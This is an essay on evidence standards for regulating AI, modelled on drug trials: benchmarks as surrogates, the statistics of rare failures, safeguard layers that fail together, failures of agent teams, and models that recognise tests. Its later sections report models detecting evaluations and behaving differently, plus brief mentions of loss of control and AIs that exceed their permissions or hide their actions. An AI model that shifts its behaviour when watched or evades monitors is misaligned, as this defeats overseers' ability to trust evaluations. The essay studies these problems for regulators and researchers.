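Abulibdeh and colleagues want regulators to ask for evidence in stages, as they do for drugs: tests on existing data before clearance, then a study of at least 500 people in ordinary clinics, and finally a trial of at least 2,000 that measures patients' health. People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually have in mind how the agency regulates drugs. It regulates AI much less strictly, and a new AI regulator modelled on the FDA could easily end up closer to that approach.

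### Surrogate endpoints and the heartbeat trial

Surrogate endpoints save drug researchers time, but they can badly mislead, as cardiologists learned in the 1980s. After a heart attack, many patients have extra heartbeats that begin in the wrong part of the heart. Those who have a lot of them are more likely to die suddenly, so doctors gave them drugs that suppress the extra beats. FDA had approved one of these drugs, flecainide, in 1985 for a more serious heart rhythm disorder, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*.

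Nobody knew whether suppressing the extra beats saved lives, so the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested it (*Preliminary report*, 1989). Its researchers selected patients whose extra beats the drugs could suppress, then randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%), according to Journal Watch (1991). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The researchers stopped giving both drugs early because of the deaths.

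Howick, the philosopher who defends trials against reasoning from mechanisms, uses the CAST case as one of his main examples. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* reports that another philosopher, Bennett Holman, sees it as a case of massive sponsorship bias, in which drug companies' financial interests distorted the research, and denies that it proves trials superior to knowledge of mechanisms. Holman's point is a useful warning for AI too, because developers choose which test results to publish when they release a model. But the number of deaths in CAST would have been strong evidence against the drugs no matter who had paid for the earlier research.

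The statistician Ross Prentice set out in 1989 what a valid surrogate must do. The treatment has to change it, and it has to predict the outcome that people care about. It must also capture the treatment's whole effect on that outcome. Once researchers know a patient's surrogate measurement, knowing which treatment the patient received should not help them predict what will happen:

chance of death, given surrogate and treatment = chance of death, given surrogate alone

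Extra heartbeats failed this last test, although they predicted death and the drugs suppressed them. Patients whose extra beats were suppressed by flecainide were in more danger than patients who had few to begin with, because the drug also had another effect on the heart.

Researchers often check a surrogate by comparing many trials. For example, drugs that lower blood pressure more also tend to prevent more strokes, so regulators accept blood pressure as an endpoint for drugs that treat high blood pressure.

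### Benchmarks as surrogates

Most published evidence about AI models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. A score is useful only as a surrogate for something else, such as whether a model will fix a company's software. In the analogy with drug trials, training corresponds to the drug. Training certainly changes scores. The remaining questions are whether a higher score predicts better results in use, and whether two models with the same score will be equally useful even if they were trained differently.

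Bean and colleagues tested this for medical advice. They compared three chatbots' scores on exam questions with how well people did using the same chatbots in ten scenarios on the same subjects. The exam score was higher in 26 of the 30 comparisons, but it hardly predicted which chatbots and scenarios people would do well with. The researchers also tried replacing the human participants with AI models simulating patients, which would be a cheap way to run such a trial. The simulated patients did better than the real people, and the two groups' results were only weakly related. All three chatbots did fairly well on the exam questions, so a study with a wider range of models might have found a closer relationship.

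A model can also get a high score without having the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. SWE-bench Verified, for years a standard test of programming, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source software projects. A model reads a bug description and changes the code, and an automatic grader then runs tests the model has not seen. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page says three people checked each problem when OpenAI helped create the benchmark in 2024. OpenAI stopped using it in February 2026, and its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

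One was faulty grading. OpenAI's engineers examined 138 problems that one of its models had not reliably solved and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems, which is 16% of the benchmark. One grader accepted only solutions containing a function with a particular name, which the problem's description never mentioned. A perfect programmer who failed all the faulty problems would have scored about 84%, and the best models had already reached 80.9%.

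The other was leaked answers. The problems and their solutions are public, and developers train models on much of the public internet. All the models OpenAI checked could reproduce some of the original fixes or the exact wording of some of the problems. Google's Gemini 3 Flash did so given only a problem's identification number. OpenAI became suspicious of its own GPT-5.2 because the model had solved 31 problems that seemed almost impossible to solve from their descriptions.

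This breaks the third of Prentice's conditions, much as flecainide did. Two models can have the same score, one because it programs well and the other because it has memorised the answers, and only the first will be much use on a new problem. Drug trials have no close equivalent, since a patient can't shrink a tumour by knowing what result the researchers hope for.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July. In eight months the best models had gone from solving 23.3% of its public problems to 80.3%, but OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the problems are broken. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that an incomplete fix could pass. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, had already dropped the benchmark because some models had copied solutions from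 the projects' records, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI prevents this kind of cheating by deleting the later history of each project before a model starts work.

Models now do a great deal of real programming, which leaked answers can't explain. But the faults in these benchmarks still matter, because OpenAI uses results like these when it decides whether a model is safe to release. Leaked answers make a model look more capable than it is, and overly strict grading makes it look less capable. Either error is a nuisance for a company comparing products, but a regulator looking for dangerous abilities should worry much more about strict grading, because it could let a dangerous model through. The regulator might reasonably accept a benchmark that exaggerates danger as a first check, and run a slower trial with people only on the models that score highly.

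### Harms that a trial can't measure

Researchers can measure a harm in a trial if the harm happens to identifiable people fairly soon and it is ethical to allow some risk of it. Bad medical advice qualifies, and so does unfair hiring, as in the trial Véliz proposed. Researchers can also measure persuasion by asking people their opinions before and after they talk to a chatbot. To study attacks and weapons, they have to use a harmless surrogate for the real act, as in the laboratory trial with novices, so their results always depend on how good the surrogate is.

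Slow social effects are harder to test. A regulator that wanted to know whether chatbots make people worse at thinking for themselves could randomly assign some schools to do without them for several years, as vaccine researchers sometimes randomise whole villages. But students would still use chatbots at home. For effects on jobs or public debate, any control group is hard to find, because people who never use AI still compete with those who do and read what they write.

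Researchers can sometimes measure part of such an effect. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied Polish doctors who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies, examinations of the bowel with a camera. When these doctors worked without AI, they found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI. The study was not randomised, and other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop. Still, it suggests that a loss of skill can appear within months, and a trial could measure that loss by including it as an endpoint.

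Drug trials don't cover slow social effects either, as a defender of the drug precedent could fairly point out. The FDA approves antibiotics on trials that measure whether patients recover, but antibiotics also make bacteria more resistant, which may eventually kill people who never took the drug. But biologists understand how resistance arises, and hospital laboratories test for it every day. Most of the social effects that people fear from AI have no such test, and people disagree about how to define some of them.

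The hardest case is loss of control, in which a very capable model could act against its developers' wishes and nobody would be able to stop it. No ethics committee would approve a trial with that as its endpoint, so developers rely on surrogates, such as how often a model disobeys instructions in a simulated office. These tests are worth running, because a model that often misbehaves in them is clearly not ready for release. But researchers could show that extra heartbeats were a bad surrogate because they could count the patients who died. Loss of control has never happened, so nobody can check how well a good score predicts that it won't.

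Engineers can estimate the risk of a nuclear meltdown without causing one because they know how pumps and valves fail and how one failure leads to another. They combine the well-measured risks of many small failures into an estimate of the risk of a meltdown. Nobody can yet do the same for a frontier model. Less serious incidents, in which AI systems exceed their permissions or hide what they have done, may become a better surrogate as researchers collect more of them.

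### Trials and the pace of releases

Even a good trial may be published after people have stopped using the product it tested. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, the same month Bean and colleagues published their results on it. The laboratory trial with novices lasted only eight weeks, but OpenAI released GPT-5 during it and GPT-5.2 before the results appeared.

Researchers face this problem during a trial as well. *CNS-Obsidian* (2025) describes a randomised comparison of GPT-4o with a model made for neurosurgeons, in which the doctors did not know which model they were using. The researchers kept the same version of their own model throughout for consistency, even though their other experiments suggested that versions with more training might know more about neurosurgery.

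Makers of narrow systems can run a new trial when they change their product. The company behind the 2018 eye disease trial later improved its software and adapted it to a cheaper handheld camera. It tested the new system in another study, with advice from the FDA, and enrolled patients from March to November 2023, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*. Nine months is not long for a product that clinics may use for years, but it is very long for a chatbot that the developer expects to replace within the year.

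However, trials of AI can be much faster than trials of most drugs. Researchers studying a heart drug have to wait to see whether patients survive, whereas a person using a chatbot makes a decision within minutes. Much of the delay in these studies came from analysing and publishing the results. Drug trials can also be fast. Britain's RECOVERY trial enrolled its first Covid patient in March 2020 and by June had shown that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, saved lives. It was able to do this because it was one large trial to which doctors could keep adding treatments.

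A regulator could run something similar for chatbots. It would keep a pool of volunteers and a stock of unpublished medical scenarios, and add each new model to the same trial as another group. It would have to recruit a fresh control group each time, because people's skill with AI also changes over time. The trial might give an answer in a few weeks, but it would not help with effects that take years to appear.

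The regulator could also make developers wait for trial results. The FDA does not shorten a drug's trial just because the company has a better molecule in the laboratory, and AI companies have some choice over how quickly they release models. Waiting would delay useful products as well as harmful ones, so a regulator would want to know which results from an older model it could apply to a new one and which it had to collect again.

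How long a trial's result stays valid depends on what the trial found. The finding that users leave out important symptoms when they consult a chatbot may hold for several generations of models, because it is mainly about people, though a chatbot that asked better questions could make it matter less. METR's finding that AI slowed down experienced programmers was probably out of date within a year. Evidence that a model gives novices little help with dangerous work is likely to go out of date soonest, since developers are trying hard to make the next model more helpful at nearly everything. A regulator would have to repeat that trial for every major release, or find a benchmark that predicts its result.

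## How many tests it takes to rule out a rare disaster

A test can measure the right thing and still be too small to catch a rare failure. Statisticians can calculate how much reassurance a test with no failures provides, and the calculation is the same for a pill and a chatbot.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails with probability p each time someone uses it. The chance that it gets through n independent tests without failing is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long run of clean tests would take a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would require luck of less than 1 in 20, so the largest p they can't rule out solves

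(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three, which the statistician James Hanley helped popularise in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) recommended it to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no major blood vessel injuries. Some reported so few operations that the true injury rate could have been 12 in 100.

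Drug regulators use the same arithmetic. ICH, a body through which regulators and drug companies agree on common guidelines, accepts 100 patients as enough to study a full year of treatment with a drug meant for long-term use. If none of them has a serious reaction, the true rate over a year is probably no higher than 3%. If a company tests a drug on 3,000 people and none of them suffers a particular harm, that harm could still affect up to 1 in 1,000 patients, or 1,000 of the first million.

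For an AI model, a million clean tests leave a failure rate of 3 in a million possible. At a billion uses a day, that is up to 3,000 failures a day. In general,

failures still possible = 3 × number of uses / number of clean tests

The developer would need 3 billion clean tests to lower the limit to one failure a day, and about 1.1 trillion to lower it to one a year.

These figures are worst cases, not estimates. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using the upper limit in further calculations can mislead people, and recommends combining the test results with other knowledge. For a drug, that includes its chemistry and the results of animal studies, but AI developers have less outside knowledge to combine with their test results.

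Many of a chatbot's failures are common enough to count directly. *ERRORQUAKE* (2026) used an AI judge to rate the severity of open models' errors on about 4,000 queries. The best models made roughly 3,000 errors per million queries in the range the paper calls catastrophic, and the worst made up to 63,000. If a model had made none, the rule of three would still have allowed up to 750 per million. The totals also depend on what counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) calculates expected incidents under three definitions. The narrowest covers only harmful answers, and the broadest also covers gibberish. One model produced gibberish 6% of the time, so the definition could change its total a great deal.

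### Why drug regulators can live with the gap

A hidden risk of 1 in 1,000 is not small, but it usually falls on the person who takes the drug and hopes to benefit from it. In *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005), FDA accepts more uncertainty about the dangers of a drug that offers an important benefit patients can't get elsewhere. Some medicines can also harm people who don't take them. The oral polio vaccine, for example, contains a weakened live virus that can spread to other people and very occasionally regains the ability to paralyse.

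Harm from a drug also tends to arrive one case at a time, which gives doctors a chance to notice it and stop. In 1998 FDA approved RotaShield, a vaccine against a virus that causes severe diarrhoea in babies, after about 10,000 infants had received it in trials. Within a year, doctors had reported 15 cases of a dangerous folding of the bowel, and health officials suspended the vaccine. Later estimates put the risk at around 1 in 10,000. The makers of the next two such vaccines each ran a trial with more than 60,000 infants and vaccinated about half of them, roughly the 30,000 needed to rule out a risk of 1 in 10,000 under the rule of three.

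Many AI failures are like this. If a chatbot gives someone a bad recipe that ruins dinner, that user bears the loss and can complain, and the developer can fix the problem. A developer whose system is used a billion times a day could reasonably accept 3,000 such failures.

When a model helps someone plan an attack, however, the user gets what they wanted and strangers are harmed. Carpenter and Ezell cite the possibility of risks spreading to other people as one reason drug-style approval may fit frontier AI badly. This spread also weakens the warning system, because a patient with a damaged liver sees a doctor, but a successful criminal has no reason to report the model.

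Copies of a model can also fail together. Patients' bodies differ, so a drug that harms 1 in 1,000 of them does so in scattered places over months. Every copy of a model has the same weights, so a bad update or a newly discovered trick can affect all of them on the same day. Ordinary software already has this problem. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many stayed down until someone repaired them by hand.

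Some failures also can't be undone. A developer can switch off a model that has helped someone release a dangerous virus, but the virus will keep spreading. A regulator worried about such an event needs to know whether it will happen even once, so a limit of 3 in a million uses offers little reassurance. The larger the possible loss, the stronger the evidence the regulator should demand.

### When a million tests are really one test

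The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the result of another. Two models could each average 3,000 failures a day in a billion daily uses. The first might fail at a steady rate of 3 in a million. The second might work perfectly on 999 days out of 1,000 and fail 3 million times on the remaining day because of a problem, perhaps in a data source that every copy reads.

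A tester who runs a million tests in one afternoon would expect about three failures from the first model, while the second would almost certainly pass every test. Because the second model's fault depends on the day, the million tests count as only one observation, and the rule of three is of no use with a sample of one. The tester would need about 3,000 days without a failure to rule out a fault that appears on one day in a thousand.

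Repeating the same questions creates a similar problem. The stress-testing experiment with three definitions of failure drew 9,000 answers from each model, but used only 90 prompts. If all 9,000 answers had been harmless, treating them as independent would give a limit of 1 in 3,000. But if some kinds of prompt are much riskier than others, the number of prompts matters more, and 90 prompts give a limit of 1 in 30 for the share that are risky. *TAME* (2026), which proposes statistical rules for accepting changes to AI systems that improve themselves, notes that dependent test items make its error figures too small.

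### What engineers did about aircraft software

Engineers faced these numbers when computers began to fly airliners. A common requirement for critical systems was less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. This was not excessive, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 1 in 10 chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, according to a calculation cited in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993). Each aircraft also has many critical systems.

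*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year by two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, calculated how long testing to that sort of standard would take. If a system is allowed to fail on only one in a billion ten-hour flights, its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours. To see one failure, testers would on average have to run one copy for 1.1 million years, or 10,000 copies for 114 years.

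Littlewood and Strigini reached much the same conclusion by asking what a person with no other reason to trust a program should believe after it has run for t hours without failing. On their assumptions,

chance of s more hours without failure = t / (t + s)

A system that has run for some time without a failure has a one-half chance of running that long again without one. Even odds of a billion more hours without a failure therefore require a billion hours of failure-free testing first. Fixing bugs doesn't help enough, because the frequent ones turn up first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without failures would show that it hadn't. AI developers face the same problem every time they retrain a model.

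One hope was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and decide the output by majority vote. Suppose each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and the system fails only when at least two fail on the same run. If they fail independently, that happens about three times in a trillion runs. At one run per second, the chance of a system failure in any given hour is about 1 in 100 million. Butler and Finelli point out that without independence, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 100.

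John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption with 27 versions of one program and a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. One explanation is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so when one team's program gets an input wrong, another team's is more likely to get it wrong too.

AI developers also combine safeguards. For example, one filter may check the request, another the answer, and a third model may monitor for suspicious behaviour. If each misses one dangerous request in 1,000, and their misses are independent, only one in a billion will get past all three. But if wording that gets past one also gets past the others, the figure may be close to one in 1,000. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) warns that this can happen when several safety layers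 use the same underlying model. Independent safeguards are still worth building, but the developer has to show that they are independent, and Butler and Finelli's argument implies that testing can't show this for very rare failures.

Regulators approved the computers anyway. According to *Design for Validation*, Britain's aviation authority certified the Airbus A320 even though its head of avionics admitted that the authority could not fully verify the software. The industry's standards set no numerical failure rate for software. They called for documented good engineering practice, and reviewers judged whether the developer had followed it. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a later standard that still does not rely on predicted failure rates, because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed". Littlewood and Strigini objected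 that good practice can't show whether a particular system is as reliable as it needs to be.

The British nuclear industry tried to avoid needing extremely reliable software. Under its guidelines, nobody could assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 times it was needed. A plant that had to be safer than that needed separate protection as well. Engineers also tried to keep the most critical functions in small, simple systems that they could analyse thoroughly.

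This second approach carries over to some uses of AI. A hospital could use ordinary software to block any morphine order above a fixed dose, whatever a chatbot recommends, and engineers can check such a limit completely. Nobody has an equally simple way to recognise every conversation that might help someone make a weapon.

### Cheap tests and deliberate searches

AI developers have an advantage over drug companies and aircraft makers because they can run thousands of copies of a model at once without endangering a patient or a passenger. Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can check quickly. If a program receives one input a month and a test takes a tenth of a second, about 16 days of testing would meet their standard.

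A power company that consults a model once a month could benefit from this exception, but a popular chatbot can't, because its users generate conversations as fast as its developer's computers can handle them. To limit the expected number of failures to one, the developer needs three tests without a failure for every future use. If a test takes as much computing as a use, the testing would take three times as much computing as running the product.

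Testing also depends on recognising a failure when it happens. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini revisited their earlier argument and said they had never meant to set one numerical limit for all systems. They wrote that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing feasible. Testing is then limited by how far people can trust the test set-up and the program that judges the results. In AI testing the judge is often another language model, and *TAME* acknowledges that its guarantee fails if such a judge has an unknown bias. A judge that doesn't recognise a new route to a poison will pass it every time, so running more tests would not reveal the failure.

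Testers can also search for failures deliberately. A person trying to trick a model will often find, in an afternoon, a serious fault that random sampling would have missed for years. This is the best way to show that a model is unsafe, but it is less useful for showing that a model is safe, because a search that finds nothing doesn't produce a failure rate. Attackers search too, and they share what they find. A wording that gets past the safeguards may appear in only one in 10 million ordinary requests, but thousands of people can use it the day after someone posts it online.

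Statisticians can combine searching with measurement. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful questions. When Llama-3.1-8B always produced its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the questions. When the researchers instead picked each word at random according to the model's probabilities and drew 10,000 answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

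Drawing that many answers is expensive, so they made an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal activity. They collected the copy's answers and gave each harmful one the weight

probability that the original gives this answer / probability that the unsafe copy gives it

Harmless answers count as zero, and the average over all the answers estimates how often the original would give a harmful one. If one in ten of the copy's answers is harmful, and the original is 1,000 times less likely to give each of those, the original's rate is about 1 in 10,000. This method, called importance sampling, needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than sampling directly from the original. But each estimate applies to only one question, and an innocent rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude.

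### Forecasting from near misses

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), written by researchers mostly at Anthropic, describes an attempt to predict failures that are too rare to appear in testing. The method uses the fact that a request can come close to causing a failure. If a model refuses two requests, but had a 1 in 100 chance of complying with the first and a 1 in a billion chance of complying with the second, the first is a near miss.

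The researchers measure this probability for every request in a test set and pick out the ten highest. They convert each probability p into a score,

score = −log(−log p)

and plot it against the logarithm of how rare such a high score is. If the points lie close to a straight line, they extend the line to much rarer requests.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 requests, one request in 100 has at least a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 in 100 chance. A tenfold increase in rarity has halved the number of zeros in the odds, from four to two. If the pattern continues, the worst of 10,000 requests will get a harmful answer about one time in 10, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in three. The developer would have good reason to worry, even though the model probably refused every request in the test.

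Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 86% of the time. Across all the test sizes they tried, forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A simpler method based on a bell curve was too low 72% of the time. To save computing, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence rather than of any harmful answer.

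Even a forecast that is off by a factor of ten can show a developer that a model needs more work. The longest forecasts covered deployments about 1,000 times the size of the test. At that ratio, a million tests would let a developer forecast risk across a billion uses, which might be one day's traffic. Jones and colleagues think the forecasts could extend further, but checking would require enormous numbers of requests. They also assumed that users would send the same mix of requests as the testers.

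Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that forecasts can fall short even when the mix of prompts stays the same. They took prompts from real users that others had marked as toxic, and forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They explain that a forecast can fail badly when users send a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. If one prompt in 100 million is unusually effective at making a model comply, a million tests will probably include none, but ten billion uses will include about 100. Near misses among ordinary prompts may give no hint that such prompts exist.

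Their remedy is to train the model so that its worst behaviour is easier to forecast. This reduced the squared error of the forecasts about 60-fold in a game where a model had to protect a password, and 14-fold in a simulated maze with rare traps. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training typically reduced the error about threefold. But the training uses a large collection of inputs to stand in for real use, so it probably gives little protection against any kind of input missing from that collection too.

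### Harms that nobody has listed

All of these methods require testers to know what they are counting. An insurer can price fire insurance because it knows how often houses burn down. Nobody has comparable figures for a frontier model escaping its developer's control, though people can describe the event and look for signs of it. The economist Frank Knight wrote in 1921 about this kind of uncertainty, in which people can list the possible events but can't assign them probabilities. Carpenter and Ezell think AI also involves what John Kay and Mervyn King call radical uncertainty, in which people can't list all the possible events.

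Passing a million tests for bomb-making instructions is no evidence about a harm that nobody tested for. When OpenAI released the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users, it had no evaluation that specifically tracked flattery, although staff had discussed the problem. Carpenter and Ezell point out that regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell expect attempts to make AI models misbehave to be similarly biased towards dangers that people have already imagined.

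Drug trials protect against surprises better than automated AI tests do, because patients tell their doctors about almost anything that happens to them, while an automated test usually records only whether an answer passed. In the early 1990s, men testing a possible heart drug for Pfizer reported erections, which the trial had not set out to study, and the company later sold the drug as Viagra.

AI developers could copy some of this openness. They can keep the transcripts and search them again when a new worry comes up, or ask people and other models to read them for anything strange. That would help with harms visible in a conversation, but not with harms that develop afterwards or from the combined effect of millions of conversations. Limiting a model's access to money, networks and laboratory equipment could also reduce the damage from a failure nobody foresaw. Similarly, a nuclear plant's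 separate shutdown system can work even if nobody predicted the fault that triggers it.

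## Whether test results carry over to real use

In 1999, researchers reported that spironolactone, an old, cheap pill, had cut deaths by 30% in a trial of people with severe heart failure. Doctors in Ontario were soon prescribing it to heart failure patients more than four times as often as in 1994. The pill can raise blood potassium enough to stop the heart. David Juurlink and colleagues found that among older heart failure patients in the province, hospital admissions for high potassium rose from 2.4 per 1,000 in 1994 to 11 per 1,000 in 2001.

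The trial was sound. Its patients were 65 years old on average, it excluded people with badly failing kidneys, and its doctors checked everyone's potassium regularly. Many of the Ontario patients were well over 70 and had weaker kidneys, and doctors tested their blood less often. The trial's finding about side effects therefore had little external validity, which is the degree to which a result found under test conditions holds in real use.

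### Reweighting the groups

Researchers who know how trial patients differ from clinic patients can correct for some of the difference. Suppose a heart drug prevents 6 deaths per 100 patients under 70, but only 2 per 100 older patients. In a trial where 80% of the patients are under 70, it prevents 5.2 deaths per 100. In a clinic where only 30% are under 70, it should prevent 3.2. The general formula is

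average effect in real use = sum over all groups of (group's share of real use × effect in that group)

The same formula works for failures of an AI model. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of short questions and on 5% of long tasks that it carries out by itself. If 95% of the tests are short questions, the overall failure rate in testing is

0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 5% ≈ 0.35%

If customers use the model half for short questions and half for long tasks, the rate becomes

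0.5 × 0.1% + 0.5 × 5% = 2.55%

The model fails about seven times as often in use as in testing, though it is no worse at either kind of work.

The accuracy of the correction depends on the data for each group. In the first mix, 1,000 tests would include only 50 long tasks. If the model failed three of them, its true failure rate on long tasks could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%, and the corrected figure could be from about 0.7% to 8%.

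Reweighting also assumes that the testers know which groups matter and that behaviour within each group is the same in the test as in use. Both assumptions can fail for drugs. Juurlink's patients differed from the trial's in age and kidney function, which doctors could have allowed for. But a 78-year-old whose potassium nobody checks is in more danger than a trial patient of the same age with the same kidney function.

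### Agents that work in teams

Pharmacologists know enough about the body to guess which groups matter for most drugs, but AI developers have much less knowledge on which to base such guesses. Recent research on AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a file system, shows how easily developers could miss an important group.

Developers mostly test agents one at a time, but customers increasingly use them in teams. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine on the same task, which was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each team's agents all ran on the same model. One acted as manager, split the job into eight parts and gave each part to a different agent.

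Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case meant death. The instructions asked for a program that would catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both. Of the 100 test patients 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people, and

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445

The agents therefore had to choose between saving patients and saving money. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote the program than when a single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for two other models, but only 5 and 1 points for the remaining two.

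A regulator could not subtract a fixed amount from a model's single-agent score. In a second experiment, the agents built a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation. This time Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, and the other four had gaps of 12 to 17.

The researchers had another model read the transcripts to find out what went wrong in the sepsis task. Agents in teams were less likely than agents working alone to run the finished program on real data, so they discovered less often that it was missing sick patients. When they did, they were less likely to fix it, since the fault was often outside their assigned part. Across all five models, programs written by a single agent caught 24 percentage points more of the cases, but only 4 points more once the researchers accounted for these behaviours. The explanation fitted the news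 task less well.

Neither a group chat nor asking the agents to review each other's work reliably helped. The best remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program and have the manager write down the safety requirements. A developer could do this easily, but only after learning that teams have the problem. The study covered only Anthropic's models, and its tasks forced a conflict between safety and cost, so gaps this large may be uncommon in ordinary work.

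In many real teams, each agent will also work for a different person. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied 77 scenarios in which several users shared something scarce: a computing budget, a queue for software changes, a clinic's calendar, or a group order or booking. It compared one agent serving everybody with a team in which each user had their own agent. Teams that could exchange messages did worse than the single agent in all four settings. For example, a user might ask for only a side dish in a group food order. The single agent honoured such requests about twice as often as the teams.

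Teams often failed because an agent placed an order or booking before it had received the request. Someone had sent that agent the request in 94 to 99% of the team runs that ended in an order or booking, but the message had arrived in time in only 47 to 67%. When the researchers blocked the agent from ordering until it had read its messages, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 73% of the runs it had previously failed, compared with 46% when they reran them without the block. In the computing setting, many agents never acted, and the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

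Most of these failures are inconvenient rather than dangerous, and a single agent that can see everyone's requests has an easier job. But tests of agents working alone would not have predicted the failures. Drug regulators seldom face this difficulty, because most drugs, unlike vaccines and antibiotics, work the same whether or not the patient's neighbours take them. An AI regulator could now add teamwork to the conditions it tests, and would then have to decide which team sizes, tasks and ways of exchanging messages to include.

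### Models that recognise a test

Spironolactone acts on a patient's kidneys in the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial. A language model, however, receives a test as text, and the text often shows that it is a test. Test awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being evaluated. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, its behaviour on a given kind of task differs between testing and use, and reweighting the tasks to match real use won't correct the result.

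Models are now very good at distinguishing tests from real use when asked to. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2 classify transcripts of its own work. It labelled 98.9 to 100% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. Most of the tests were recognizable from obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. Some of its mistakes on real conversations were understandable, because the users were trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

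That experiment measured what the model could detect when asked, which may be more than it detected while working. Williams and colleagues therefore also searched the reasoning GPT-5.2 wrote out as it worked. The reasoning mentioned being in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends, in 1.2 to 26.8% of samples from such tests, compared with 0.018% in real conversations.

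The highest figure so far comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models before release. AISI published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) on 2 December. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reports in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026) that in one AISI test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading it.

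Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that test awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the American level within a few months.

In Anthropic's own, narrower measurement of Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools examined transcripts from the company's automated tests of the model's behaviour, and a judge scored how far test awareness had affected what the model did. In 43% of the transcripts, the judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36% for three earlier Claude models. These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong post. Cheema credits Anthropic with acknowledging that test awareness lowers its confidence in the model's safety, but objects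 that the company gives hardly any estimate of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

Anthropic still rated the risk from misaligned behaviour as low, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agrees. At least one outside evaluator has been more cautious about a frontier model. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that the evaluator declined to judge the model's alignment because the model remarked on being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

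### What a model's remarks show about its conduct

A model that writes "this may be a test" has raised the possibility but may not have concluded that it's true, and it may act as it would have anyway. The remark is a reason to doubt that a good test result will carry over to real use, but it doesn't show that the model behaves badly outside tests.

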